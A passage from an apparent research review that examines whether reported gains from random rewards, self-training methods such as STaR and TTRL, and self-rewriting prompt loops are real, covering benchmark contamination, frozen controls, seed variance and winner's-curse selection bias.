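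This is strong evidence of contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the incomplete MATH500 questions correctly. That is more than the 49.4% it scored on the complete questions in *Spurious Rewards*, where it had a less suitable prompt. The AIME figures also make contamination a more likely explanation for a result in Hochlehnert and colleagues' re-test, where two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on AIME'24 but not on AIME'25.

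It is harder to show that contamination causes the gains from random rewards. Wu and colleagues reasoned that if the model's mathematical ability were the cause, random rewards should also work on problems it had never seen. To test this, they used a program to generate RandomCalculation, a set of arithmetic expressions built from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained the model separately on 700 five-step and 700 ten-step problems, and kept 300 of each for testing.

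The answers are long decimals that the model almost never gets exactly right, so the correct reward gave partial credit. For an answer a and a true value b, it was essentially

reward = 1 − ½ × min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ × min(|a − b|/|b|, 1)

An answer of 100.5 when the true value is 100 would earn about 0.75. With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains, which faded on the ten-step problems. When Wu and colleagues inverted the reward, so that better answers earned less, performance collapsed.

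But RandomCalculation differs from MATH500 in more than contamination. Long decimal arithmetic is a different skill from solving competition problems, and the model was bad at it. Random rewards may have failed because the model had no useful habit to strengthen, rather than because it had no memorised answers to retrieve. Better evidence would come from new problems in the style of MATH500 that the untrained model solves as often as the originals. Shao and colleagues observed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answers correctly when the numbers in familiar benchmark questions change, which a model that had only memorised the answers could not do.

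Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memory inside the model. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability, during training with incorrect rewards. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's perplexity fell on the correct answers but rose on the full text, including the question. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. They then copied internal activity from the trained model into the version from before this training, layer by layer, and traced the retrieval of answers to layers 18 to 20. They could raise or lower the model's score on contaminated questions by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in those layers.

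These experiments show where training changed the model, but they are weaker evidence that the change was in recalling memorized answers. Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which also includes any question the model learned to solve. They also chose Minerva as one of their two main contaminated benchmarks because its scores changed so much, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost none of Minerva's questions in Wu's test.

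### Gains without contamination

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose that surprising training results depend on whether the model can already do the task, which they measure with pass@k. To separate this ability from contamination, they used logic puzzles as well as mathematics. Neither of their two models could complete the text of any question from Operation, a set of puzzles with newly defined mathematical operators, but both had a high pass@k on it. SynLogic, another set of puzzles, was also uncontaminated, but both models did very badly on it.

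| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: MATH500 | Operation | SynLogic | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: MATH500 | Operation | SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 27.2 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 60.4 | 0.8 |
| Correct rewards | 71.0 | 82.4 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 76.0 | 21.0 |
| Random rewards | 57.5 | 53.6 | 10.2 | 26.8 | 69.2 | 0.0 |
| Incorrect rewards | 57.0 | 60.8 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 70.0 | 0.8 |
| Format rewards | 55.3 | 37.2 | 1.5 | 31.5 | 68.8 | 0.8 |
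| One selected problem | 65.2 | 69.2 | 0.8 | 30.3 | 69.2 | 0.8 |

Qwen's gain of 26.4 points on Operation from random rewards is good evidence that such gains don't require contamination. Llama's gains on the same test from bad rewards are only two or three standard errors, if the test has 250 questions, as the scores suggest. Other results don't fit the expected pattern. Random rewards raised Qwen's SynLogic score from 1.5 to 10.2, when they should have had no effect. On a second uncontaminated set that both models were supposed to be good at, random rewards added 13.6 points for Qwen and 0.8 for Llama, while incorrect rewards lowered both scores.

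Training on one problem followed a similar pattern. On MATH500, it gave Qwen most of the benefit of the full training set but did not help Llama. It helped neither model on SynLogic. Choosing the problem carefully made little difference. Training on a randomly chosen problem took Qwen to 58.7 on MATH500 in one case and 63.0 in another, compared with 65.2 for the carefully chosen problem. When the single training problem was a logic puzzle that the model could sometimes solve, the model improved on puzzles of the same type but not on other types.

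The results of training on a single problem also depend on details of the training setup. Qwen2.5-7B scored only 54.8 on MATH500 when Shao and colleagues trained it this way, while the model released by the method's developers scored 71.2. Shao and colleagues suspect the difference arose because they left a term out of the training objective to match their other experiments.

*Mirage or Method?* also tests training on negative samples only, which penalizes wrong answers without directly rewarding right ones. After this training, Qwen scored 68.7 on MATH500, almost as high as after ordinary training. On SynLogic, it scored 1.5, compared with 24.8 after training on right answers alone. Penalizing wrong answers can help a model that already has a good method by making it use bad methods less often, but it teaches little to a model that is nearly always wrong.

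### Random rewards on OLMo

Random rewards also raised the scores of a model from outside the Qwen family. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took versions of OLMo-2-7B saved during its original training and trained each further on synthetic school arithmetic, with either correct or random rewards. A version from the end of the main training on web text scored 2.5% before this added training. Correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, and random rewards added 4.3. The next version had just begun mid-training, a later stage with selected, more task-focused text. It scored 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

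Four of the eight runs behind that average reached 59.0 to 77.5%, so the other four must have gained almost nothing on average. The effect also appeared and disappeared during mid-training. Across twelve saved versions, the average change under random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and it exceeded 10 points in only three. Shao and colleagues could easily have found no effect in OLMo just because of the version they tested.

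Mao and colleagues also tested whether the gains depend on how accurate a model's answers are. They trained the two versions of OLMo on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, and ran each combination 16 times. With answers written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points and the later one 4.5. With answers written by the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7. The accuracy of the answers cannot explain the difference between the two models, because both learned from the same answers.

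In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The best of 32 runs is weak evidence of how a typical run would do, but a rise of 48 points is far too large to be evaluation noise. The instruction may have been enough to make the model use a problem-solving approach that training then happened to strengthen in some runs.

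*Checking the Checkers* treats the cause of these gains as an open question, because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The explanations are also compatible, since clipping and chance can explain why a model changes without useful feedback, and code reasoning or memorised answers can explain why the change raises its score. Contamination probably contributes to the gains on MATH500, but it cannot explain the gains on Operation or synthetic arithmetic.

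### What a random-reward control adds

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 21-point gain disproves the assumption that a large gain must come from the information in the reward. But one model's results cannot establish a general rule, and Shao and colleagues point out that much of the research on RLVR relied on Qwen models. They tried two published methods, test-time reinforcement learning and training on a single problem, on ten models. Both worked on Qwen models and, with few exceptions, failed on the others. Adding a model from another family to a study helps more than adding a second Qwen model, because models in the same family share training data and behavior. Yan and colleagues found that even the newer Qwen3-8B shows the same signs of contamination.

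A random-reward control can change the conclusion of a study. In *Mirage or Method?*, correct rewards added 30.2 points on MATH500 for Qwen and 6.1 for Llama, so the training seems to work five times as well on Qwen. But correct rewards beat random rewards by 13.5 points for Qwen and 11.8 for Llama, so the information in the reward helped both models about equally. The comparison with the untrained model is still necessary because random rewards made Llama worse, and a method can beat a control that got worse without improving on the untrained model.

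Comparison with random or wrong rewards matters most for methods that base rewards on the model's own votes or confidence instead of correct answers. Training with majority-vote rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 27.1 points, only 5.7 points more than training with random rewards did.

Mao and colleagues prove that if rewards are independent of the answers, replacing the program that checks the answers with any other would not change the distribution of training runs. This holds only if researchers also decide when to stop training and which version to keep without using the correct answers. Keeping the version with the best test score uses information about those answers.

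A single random-reward run is not enough as a control, because its score may rise or fall by chance. When results are as divided as OLMo's, even the average of eight runs has a standard error of about 10 points. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Shao and colleagues recommend including random-reward controls and testing several model families. Each of their runs took about 24 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, so eight control runs for one model would take about eight days on the same machine.

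## Self-training compared with a model that never trained

A random-reward run shows how much of a gain depends on the information in the reward. To see how much apparent change comes from the testing alone, researchers can put a copy of the model through the same tests without training it. This copy is called a frozen control. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) used one in *Phantom Gains* to examine STaR and two methods modelled on TTRL. They found that several common ways of measuring self-improvement show gains and losses even in a model that has not changed.

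### How STaR and TTRL work

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) prompted GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, with about ten problems that had their reasoning written out. Each round of fine-tuning on the model's correct attempts started from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting, so the improvement from round to round was in the set of training examples.

Without hints, this loop eventually stalls because the model gets no training examples from problems it never solves. When Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint, they removed the hint from the training example, so it looked as if the model had found the solution unaided.

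On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in the prompt and 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers without reasoning. STaR reached 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. The test has 1,221 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The gains are too large to be noise, even though the team reported the best result of each run. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, STaR raised the score from 3.1% to 10.1%, and hints added another 0.6 points, less than one standard error.

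A model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. On a question with five options, a random guess is right 20% of the time, and STaR then trains on whatever reasoning came before the guess. Sampling at a higher temperature produced more correct answers with faulty reasoning and led to worse models. Zelikman and colleagues suggested replacing the known answers with a majority vote, so that a model could learn from questions alone.

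In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on its own most common answers. The model answered each question 64 times, and 32 of those attempts were used for training. Each of the 32 earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer among the 64 and 0 otherwise. GRPO then updated the model, and the updated model produced new answers to vote with on the next pass. The training questions were the benchmark questions themselves, without their answers. For AIME'24, training went through the 30 problems 80 times.

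Zuo and colleagues report that self-training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9 to 40.2 on AIME'24 and from 46.7 to 83.4 on MATH500, and raised the newer Qwen3-8B from 26.9 to 46.7 on AIME'24. Some of this gain probably comes from low starting scores, since Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 20.7 and 64.3 for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The limit on answer length may have lowered the starting scores. On the easiest MATH500 problems, a smaller Qwen model's average answer shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624 during training, under a limit of 3,072, so the untrained model probably kept writing until it hit the limit. Still, 40.2 is nearly twice the higher starting score of 20.7. Zuo and colleagues also report gains of 5 to 18 points on MATH500 for Llama and Mistral models, although Shao and colleagues found that the method mostly failed outside the Qwen family.

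Surprisingly, this works on AIME'24, where the first votes gave the correct answer to only 37% of the problems. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the rewards were correct anyway. Suppose that 11 of 64 attempts agree on a wrong number, 5 are correct, and the other 48 are wrong in different ways. The wrong number wins the vote, but the 48 scattered attempts correctly get a 0, so 75% of the rewards are correct. This percentage makes the training signal look better than it is, because every attempt that gets a 1 is wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how such an answer can then win a larger share of the vote in each round. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites further reports of failure and collapse.

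### More ability or more reliability

After training with TTRL, a small Qwen model scored more than 20 points higher on AMC than its own initial majority vote. Zuo and colleagues treat that vote as the natural upper limit of self-training, and conclude that the model exceeded it through its own training. But the majority answer can be wrong on a problem that the model still solves in one attempt out of ten. Training that made the model solve such problems regularly would beat the initial vote without adding any solution that the model could not already produce.

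Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) describe self-improvement as sharpening. In their account, a model scores its own answers and shifts probability towards those that were already likely. Its first attempt is then right more often, although it has learned nothing new.

Pass@k results support this view. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR. The trained models did better at pass@1, but the untrained models overtook them when both had many attempts per problem, such as 256. Suppose an untrained model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 47.5%, while average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw the same pattern in DeepScaleR on some benchmarks.

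Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that reinforcement learning does add ability if it runs for long enough. They report that their trained model can solve some tasks that its starting model cannot solve in any number of attempts. Their model, Nemotron-RR, improved on every benchmark when Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested it. It is clearly much better at pass@1, but sharpening could also produce that gain.

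STaR's results on addition also look like new ability. Before training, GPT-J added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time and longer numbers almost never, even with worked examples in the prompt. After 16 rounds, its accuracy on numbers of one to five digits was 89.5%. Without hints, it learned each length only after mastering the previous one. But STaR used known answers, which brought in information from outside the model, so this is weaker evidence about a model that learns only from its own votes.

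A crossover in pass@k does not prove that training adds nothing. Training makes a model's answers less varied, which lowers pass@k for large k even if its best reasoning has improved. Greater reliability on single steps can also amount to a new ability on long tasks. A model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time. It is therefore more useful to test whether training helps with problems that the model rarely or never solves in a stated number of attempts, as Xu and colleagues did.

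### The design of *Phantom Gains*

Xu and colleagues compared four methods of training Qwen3-8B with LoRA over three rounds of 256 problems. Their version of STaR fine-tuned the model on its own attempts that matched the known answer. Majority-vote fine-tuning used attempts that matched the most common answer among eight. The third method, which is closer to TTRL, used the same vote as a reward for reinforcement learning. The fourth was distillation, using only correct solutions from gpt-oss-120b, a much larger OpenAI model.

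Distillation from a stronger model was the positive control. It does not count as self-improvement, but if the measurement could not detect new ability after distillation, finding none after self-training would be weak evidence that there was none. In the main comparison, all methods drew on the same problems, none of which appeared in the tests. Majority-vote fine-tuning and distillation each kept about 250 examples per round. STaR kept 205 to 220 because it discarded problems on which no attempt was correct.

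Before training and after each round, the model answered every test problem 128 times. A problem counted as solved if at least 59% of the answers were correct and as unsolved if fewer than 41% were. In between, it kept its previous status, so that a small wobble around 50% would not register as a change. (At the start there was no previous status, and the dividing line was 50%.)

Xu and colleagues used different problems to look for gains and losses, because a model can't newly solve a problem it already solves or lose one it never solved. They looked for new ability on the 60 problems of AIME 2025 and 2026, where the untrained model scored about 18%. They looked for losses on 1,163 problems from the MATH training set that the untrained model had solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They also used 200 problems from MATH500.

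### Seven measurement failures

The frozen control and a few similar checks exposed seven mistakes that would each have led to a false conclusion. The costs are what Xu and colleagues paid for computing.

| Mistake | False conclusion | Check that exposed it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging each problem by one greedy answer | An untrained model loses 1.5 problems for each one it gains | Frozen control, with 128 answers per problem | $27 |
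| Counting a single success as a newly reached problem | Majority-vote training reaches 14% of the hardest problems for the first time | The same count for the frozen control | $0 |
| Ignoring answers that the token limit cut off | Distillation destroys the most ability | Recording how many answers were cut off | $0 |
| Testing too few problems | STaR and majority-vote training have the same effect | Calculating the necessary sample size first | $88 |
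| Using one training seed | Majority-vote training loses fewer problems than STaR | At least three training seeds | $282 |
| Testing safety with ten prompts | Self-training makes the model refuse harmful requests less often | A larger set of prompts | $2 |
| Measuring the frozen control once | Requiring two successes removes all false gains | Reusing every evaluation of the untrained model | $0 |

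The whole study cost about $3,200, so these checks were a modest part of it. Training seeds were the only expensive one.

Even an unchanged model can get different results on two greedy tests, although greedy decoding always chooses the most probable next token and should give the same answer every time. When Xu and colleagues tested the frozen model twice on the 200 MATH500 problems, it appeared to lose the ability to solve 9 problems and gain the ability to solve 6. When they judged each problem by 128 answers instead, only one changed status. On the larger set of 1,163 problems, the greedy result changed for 18.9%.

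The main cause is batching. A server usually processes several requests together, and the composition of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the sum. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference like this in the last digit can change which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards may differ. In one geometry problem, two greedy answers from the frozen model were identical for 1,523 characters and then diverged, one ending in the correct answer, 180, and the other in 120.

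Xu and colleagues tested this explanation. When they sent 64 requests at a time, 16 of 200 verdicts changed between two runs, compared with 4 of 200 when they sent one request at a time. Batching by the provider may explain the remaining changes, since the team used a hosted service and could not control what else the server was processing.

**Newly reached problems.** Some researchers count a problem as new ability if the model failed it in every attempt before training and solved it at least once afterwards. By this rule, the frozen model newly reached 7 of the 25 AIME problems it had failed the first time. This can happen by chance. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts, and if it does, it still has a 72% chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 128.

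Requiring two correct answers would exclude all seven of these problems, since each had exactly one in 128, but the stricter rule works this well only for that one pair of evaluations. Every training run had begun by testing the untrained model, which gave Xu and colleagues eleven independent evaluations and 110 ordered pairs. Across those pairs, an untrained model newly reached 5.8% of the problems even when the rule required two correct answers. A model trained by majority vote on the AIME questions themselves newly reached 4.8% by the same rule, so this result was no evidence of new ability. Four evaluations would have been too few to show this, because estimates from four ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four were used.

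Xu and colleagues replaced the counting rule with Fisher's exact test. They pooled the untrained model's eleven evaluations, which gave 1,408 attempts at each problem, and compared these with the trained model's 128. Suppose the untrained model never solved a problem and the trained model solved it twice. If training had no effect, the two successes would be equally likely to fall anywhere among the 1,536 attempts. The chance that both fell among the trained model's 128 is (128/1,536) × (127/1,535), or 0.007. For a single success, the chance is 1 in 12, so one success is weak evidence that training had an effect.

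Testing 60 problems at a .05 threshold could produce about three false alarms, so the team also applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among detected improvements to 5%. To check the procedure, they treated each of the eleven untrained evaluations in turn as if it came from a trained model. None of these 660 tests detected an improvement.

**Cut-off answers.** On the 1,163 problems, the distilled model appeared to lose 177 problems and gain 161, but it had picked up its teacher's wordy style and often reached the 2,048-token limit before answering. Among finished answers, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%, while STaR's rose from 65.5% to 70.2%. This comparison probably overstates distillation's advantage, because answers to easy problems are more likely to finish. Xu and colleagues report that the share of cut-off answers rose from 16.5% to 65.3% after the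 first round. The 65.3% figure is hard to reconcile with the model's 61.0% accuracy at that point, since a cut-off answer counts as wrong. The accuracies at the end of training imply that about 35% of answers were cut off by then, which is still enough to make the count of losses meaningless.

The pilot and the safety test were both too small to be conclusive. Only problems near the dividing line are likely to change status, and the pilot's 112 problems produced 24 changes. Detecting the difference it suggested between STaR and majority-vote training would take about 249 changes for each method. With ten prompts, the safety test showed a 10-point fall in the share of harmful requests that the model refused after STaR training, but the effect disappeared with 50 prompts. Even with 50, three repeats of the test on the same majority-vote model showed changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, and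 the −11.5-point change was statistically significant. The data rule out a change of much more than 11 points, but not a smaller one that would still matter.

### What training changed

These are the results on the 60 AIME problems. The last three columns show how many problems improved significantly, grouped by how often the untrained model solved them in 1,408 attempts.

| Method | Training seed | Change in accuracy | Never solved (10 problems) | Solved 1–5 times (12) | Solved more often (38) |
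|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, fine-tuning | 0 | +3.3 | 0 | 2 | 17 |
| | 1 | −1.5 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| | 2 | +0.7 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| STaR | 0 | +1.8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Majority vote, reinforcement learning | 0 | +1.6 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Distillation | 0 | +13.0 | 3 | 7 | 26 |
| | 1 | +14.7 | 4 | 7 | 26 |
| | 2 | +15.8 | 2 | 6 | 25 |
| Frozen control | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A paper that reported only the first run of majority-vote fine-tuning would have shown a gain of 3.3 points. The gain is real for that model. With 128 answers per problem, the untrained model's scores all lay within about a point of each other, so evaluation noise can't explain it. But the second run, with the same data and settings, made the model worse. The three runs average +0.8 points, with a 95% interval of about −5 to 7, so it's unclear whether the method helps. For distillation, the interval is about 11 to 18 points.

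The same instability appeared when Xu and colleagues repeated the training and tested for losses on 175 of the 1,163 problems. Majority-vote fine-tuning changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. It lost fewer problems than it gained in the first run and more in the other two. STaR gained 5.6, 5.6 and 6.9 points, so known answers seem to make self-training more reliable and more effective. Lin and colleagues (2026) had reported that TTRL loses more problems than it gains. A single run of majority-vote fine-tuning could have supported or contradicted that finding.

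Reinforcement learning with the majority vote was even more erratic. In all three AIME runs, the model ended up repeating itself until it hit the token limit. This affected every answer after one round in one run, 96% after two rounds in another, and 76% after three rounds in the run shown in the table. In the run where 96% of answers were affected, the majority vote's accuracy on the training problems rose from 77.9% to 85.1% just before the model became unusable, so a team watching only the vote would have thought training was going well. However, Xu and colleagues tried only one learning rate and left out GRPO's usual clipping step. The same method worked without collapse on easier problems, so these failures do not show that majority-vote rewards generally ruin a model.

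Of the 22 problems that the untrained model solved at most five times, distillation improved 8 to 11 per run, and the self-training methods improved 0 to 2. Distillation's lead over majority-vote fine-tuning is more significant (p = .000002) than its lead over STaR (p = .008), which had only one run. The count for distillation may be too low, because the token limit cut off more than a third of the distilled model's answers.

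Distillation raised accuracy much more overall, so it might have helped with rarely solved problems only because it helped with everything. Xu and colleagues tested this with a statistical model that accounts for each method's overall gain. Even then, distillation raised the odds of a correct answer on rarely solved problems about seven times as much as STaR did. But the model uses STaR as its reference point, and STaR also raised the odds more on rarely solved problems than on others. The analysis therefore shows that distillation was better than self-training at reaching rare solutions, but it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that self-training helped equally at every level of difficulty.

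The evidence is much weaker for the ten problems that the untrained model never solved. Distillation improved five of them in at least one run and self-training improved two, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = .35). Xu and colleagues write that no self-trained model solved any of the ten more than once in 128 attempts, but their results table contradicts this. It lists one improved problem for STaR and one for majority-vote fine-tuning, and the test needs at least two successes to detect an improvement.

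On the 1,163 problems chosen to reveal losses, STaR raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, from 55.0% to 60.6%. It gained 149 problems and lost 106 that the model had solved before. Majority-vote fine-tuning gained 145 and lost 88. The frozen control, tested the same number of times, typically gained 10 and lost 8. The frozen model's success rate never changed by more than 23.4 percentage points on any problem, and more than half of the losses under each training method were larger than that.

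One of the lost problems asks for the difference between the numbers of ones and zeros in 199 written in binary. The model solved it in 104 of 128 attempts before training, but in only 8 after majority-vote fine-tuning. In the example Xu and colleagues print, the trained model still converts the number correctly to 11000111, but counts six ones instead of five. The 106 losses are about 15% of the problems in this set that the model had solved at the start. Xu and colleagues chose problems that were close to the dividing line and therefore easy to lose, so this percentage does not measure how much of a model's overall ability is lost through STaR.

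These results fit the sharpening account, but they cover only three rounds of training, or roughly 270 updates, so they cannot refute the claim that prolonged reinforcement learning adds ability. They also cover only one model family. The training problems were much easier than AIME. STaR kept a correct solution for most of them from the start, and practice on problems that a model can already solve is unlikely to teach it to solve much harder ones.

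The results also don't explain the much larger gains that Zuo and colleagues reported for the same model. When Xu and colleagues used majority-vote fine-tuning on the AIME questions themselves, as TTRL does, Qwen3-8B improved by only 2.5 points, compared with 19.8 on AIME'24 in the TTRL paper. Fine-tuning uses only the attempts that win the vote, whereas TTRL also makes the losing attempts less probable. The TTRL run was also far longer. The tests differ too, because the AIME'24 problems were public well before the model's training data ended in March 2025 and the AIME 2026 problems were not.

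### Self-training on logic puzzles

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measures how much worse a model performs when it learns without correct answers. It uses Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. A program generates the puzzles, each with exactly one solution, and puzzles with more people are harder.

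The same model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and then judged each solution 16 times. Solutions it judged correct in at least 60% of these checks became good examples, and those it judged wrong in at least 60% became bad ones. Training made the good examples more probable relative to the bad. For comparison, Qi and colleagues trained the model in the same way but used the true solutions to determine which examples were good.

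Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion weights, improved from 31.0% to 40.7% after one round of self-training. Three rounds brought it to 44.1%, and two rounds with easier puzzles first brought it to 44.8%. Training on true solutions in both rounds brought it to 53.3%. Self-training therefore achieved somewhat more than half of the gain from true solutions, although 44.8% was the best score among four settings, the lowest of which scored 40.1%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained only 2.1 points from self-training, compared with 13.3 from true solutions.

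A larger Gemma model, with 12 billion weights, came much closer to the result with true solutions. It improved from 47.5% to 52.8% by criticising and revising its own solutions, against 53.6% with true solutions. Qi and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models may need correct answers less. But the comparison is uneven, because the true-solution version had only one round of training and no revision step. A second round with true solutions raised the smaller model from 46.6% to 53.3%, so the larger one could probably have scored above 53.6%.

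Qi and colleagues also found evidence of sharpening. Over three rounds of self-training, the smaller Gemma model's pass@1 rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while its pass@32 rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. On MATH500, pass@1 rose by 2.5 points and pass@32 by 0.2. Unlike the models Yue and colleagues tested, this one became more reliable without solving fewer problems when given many attempts. A stable average can still hide gains on some puzzles and losses on others, as Xu and colleagues found when they examined STaR's rising accuracy.

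The logic-puzzle scores are averages over four evaluation seeds, and Qi and colleagues do not report repeated training runs. The 13-point gain on the puzzles is far larger than the differences between training seeds in *Phantom Gains*, but the gains of 2.1 points for Qwen and 2.5 points on MATH500 are not, and another training run might have produced neither.

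## Loops that keep whichever version scores better

Self-improving systems that rewrite their own instructions or software, rather than the model's weights, mostly run the same loop. A proposer, usually a language model, suggests a change. The system scores the changed version on a selection set, keeps it if it scores higher than the current version, and otherwise discards it. Researchers call this rule greedy acceptance. It prevents the selection score from falling, but the system may not get better.

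### A loop in which no change helps

In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen and colleagues calculate what such a loop would report if none of its changes made any difference. Suppose it scores the starting version and 99 proposals, all equally good, and the errors in the 100 scores are independent. The second version has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the first. The third has a 1 in 3 chance of being the best so far, and the last has a 1 in 100 chance. The expected number of accepted changes is the sum of these chances:

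1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The loop ends with the version that had the highest of 100 noisy scores. If the errors follow a normal curve, that score is on average 2.51 standard errors too high, an upward bias called the winner's curse. The starting version's score is correct on average, so the measured gain averages about 2.5 standard errors when the true gain is zero.

At 50% accuracy on 16 questions, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/16), or 12.5 points, so the apparent gain is about 31 points. On 256 questions the standard error is 3.1 points and the apparent gain about 8. (Ties are common with only 16 questions, and a tie doesn't count as an improvement, so the loop would accept somewhat fewer than 4.2 changes.)

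In real loops the errors are not independent, because all versions answer the same questions and most proposals are rewrites of the current version. Versions that give similar answers share good and bad luck, which cancels out when the loop compares their scores. If any two versions disagreed on only 10% of questions, the apparent gain on 16 questions would be about 14 points instead of 31, and if all versions gave identical answers, the loop would accept no new version.

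The apparent gain can also be larger than in this calculation. A proposer that sees which selection questions the current version got wrong can write the answers to those questions into the new instructions. The calculation is therefore a useful reference point, but not an upper or lower limit for real loops.

### How much of the winner's lead is real

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) model a loop that writes several candidates per round and keeps the one that scores best. Each candidate's measured gain is its true gain plus two errors. One error is the candidate's own luck on the selection set. The other is the same for all candidates in the round, because they are all compared with the same current version. If that version was lucky on the selection set, every candidate's measured gain is smaller by the same amount, so the same candidate still wins.

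Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true gains and e the standard deviation of their own errors. The winner's lead is the difference between its score and the average score of the round's candidates. On average,

real share of the winner's lead = s² / (s² + e²)

With four candidates, the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is 1.03 × √(s² + e²) on average, where s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true scores and e is the standard deviation of the measurement error. If s is 6 points and e is 8 points on a 16-question selection set, the winner leads by 10.3 points on average, of which 3.7 are real and 6.6 are luck. With 256 questions, e falls to 2 points and the average lead falls to 6.5 points, 90% of which is real.

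The bias is worse when most proposals lower the true score. Suppose a proposal lowers it by 8 points and the loop measures the change with a standard error of 8 points. The loop will accept the proposal 16% of the time, and when it does, the measured gain will average about 4 points.

Proposed rewrites were usually harmful in Hu and Tang's experiments. They had small Qwen2.5 models rewrite their own instructions for three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and school mathematics (GSM8K). Each run began with a single sentence such as "Classify the question." In every round, the model saw its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions. On TREC, most first rewrites helped. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task.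 When 16 questions were used to choose the winning version, 1 to 51% of its lead was real.

### A preregistered test

Hu and Tang then wrote down five hypotheses and tested them in new runs. They used four combinations of model and task, ran each condition with eight different seeds for up to 20 rounds, and measured accuracy on 600 held-out questions. Their plan was a dated file last changed 13 minutes before the first run, which gives readers less assurance than a public registry entry would.

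These are the results for greedy acceptance with selection sets of 16, 64 and 256 questions. The real gain is the improvement on the held-out questions. The gap is the final version's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy.

| Model and task | Real gain: 16 | 64 | 256 | Gap: 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
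| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 |

The gap shrinks as the selection set grows, from 13–20 points with 16 questions to 1–5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77 (p = .058). Twenty rounds of four rewrites produce 80 candidates. If their errors were independent, the expected gap would be about 30 points on 16 questions at 50% accuracy. The actual gaps were smaller, as expected when candidates resemble each other.

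The other hypotheses did less well. Hu and Tang expected real gains to increase with the size of the selection set. The gains increased on TREC, by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger, but not clearly on GSM8K, where the difference was 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.2. They also expected loops with 16 questions to make the model worse on Banking77, as three earlier runs had suggested. In the new runs, held-out accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, within the noise, while the selection score rose by 12.5. The results did not support the last two hypotheses, which predicted that stricter acceptance rules would beat greedy acceptance over whole runs.

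The TREC results show that a loop can make large gains even when its selection scores overstate them. With 256 selection questions, the 7B model's eight runs accepted 54 changes, and 16 of these lowered held-out accuracy. Only three lowered it by more than 1.8 points, and the runs still gained 20.4 points on average.

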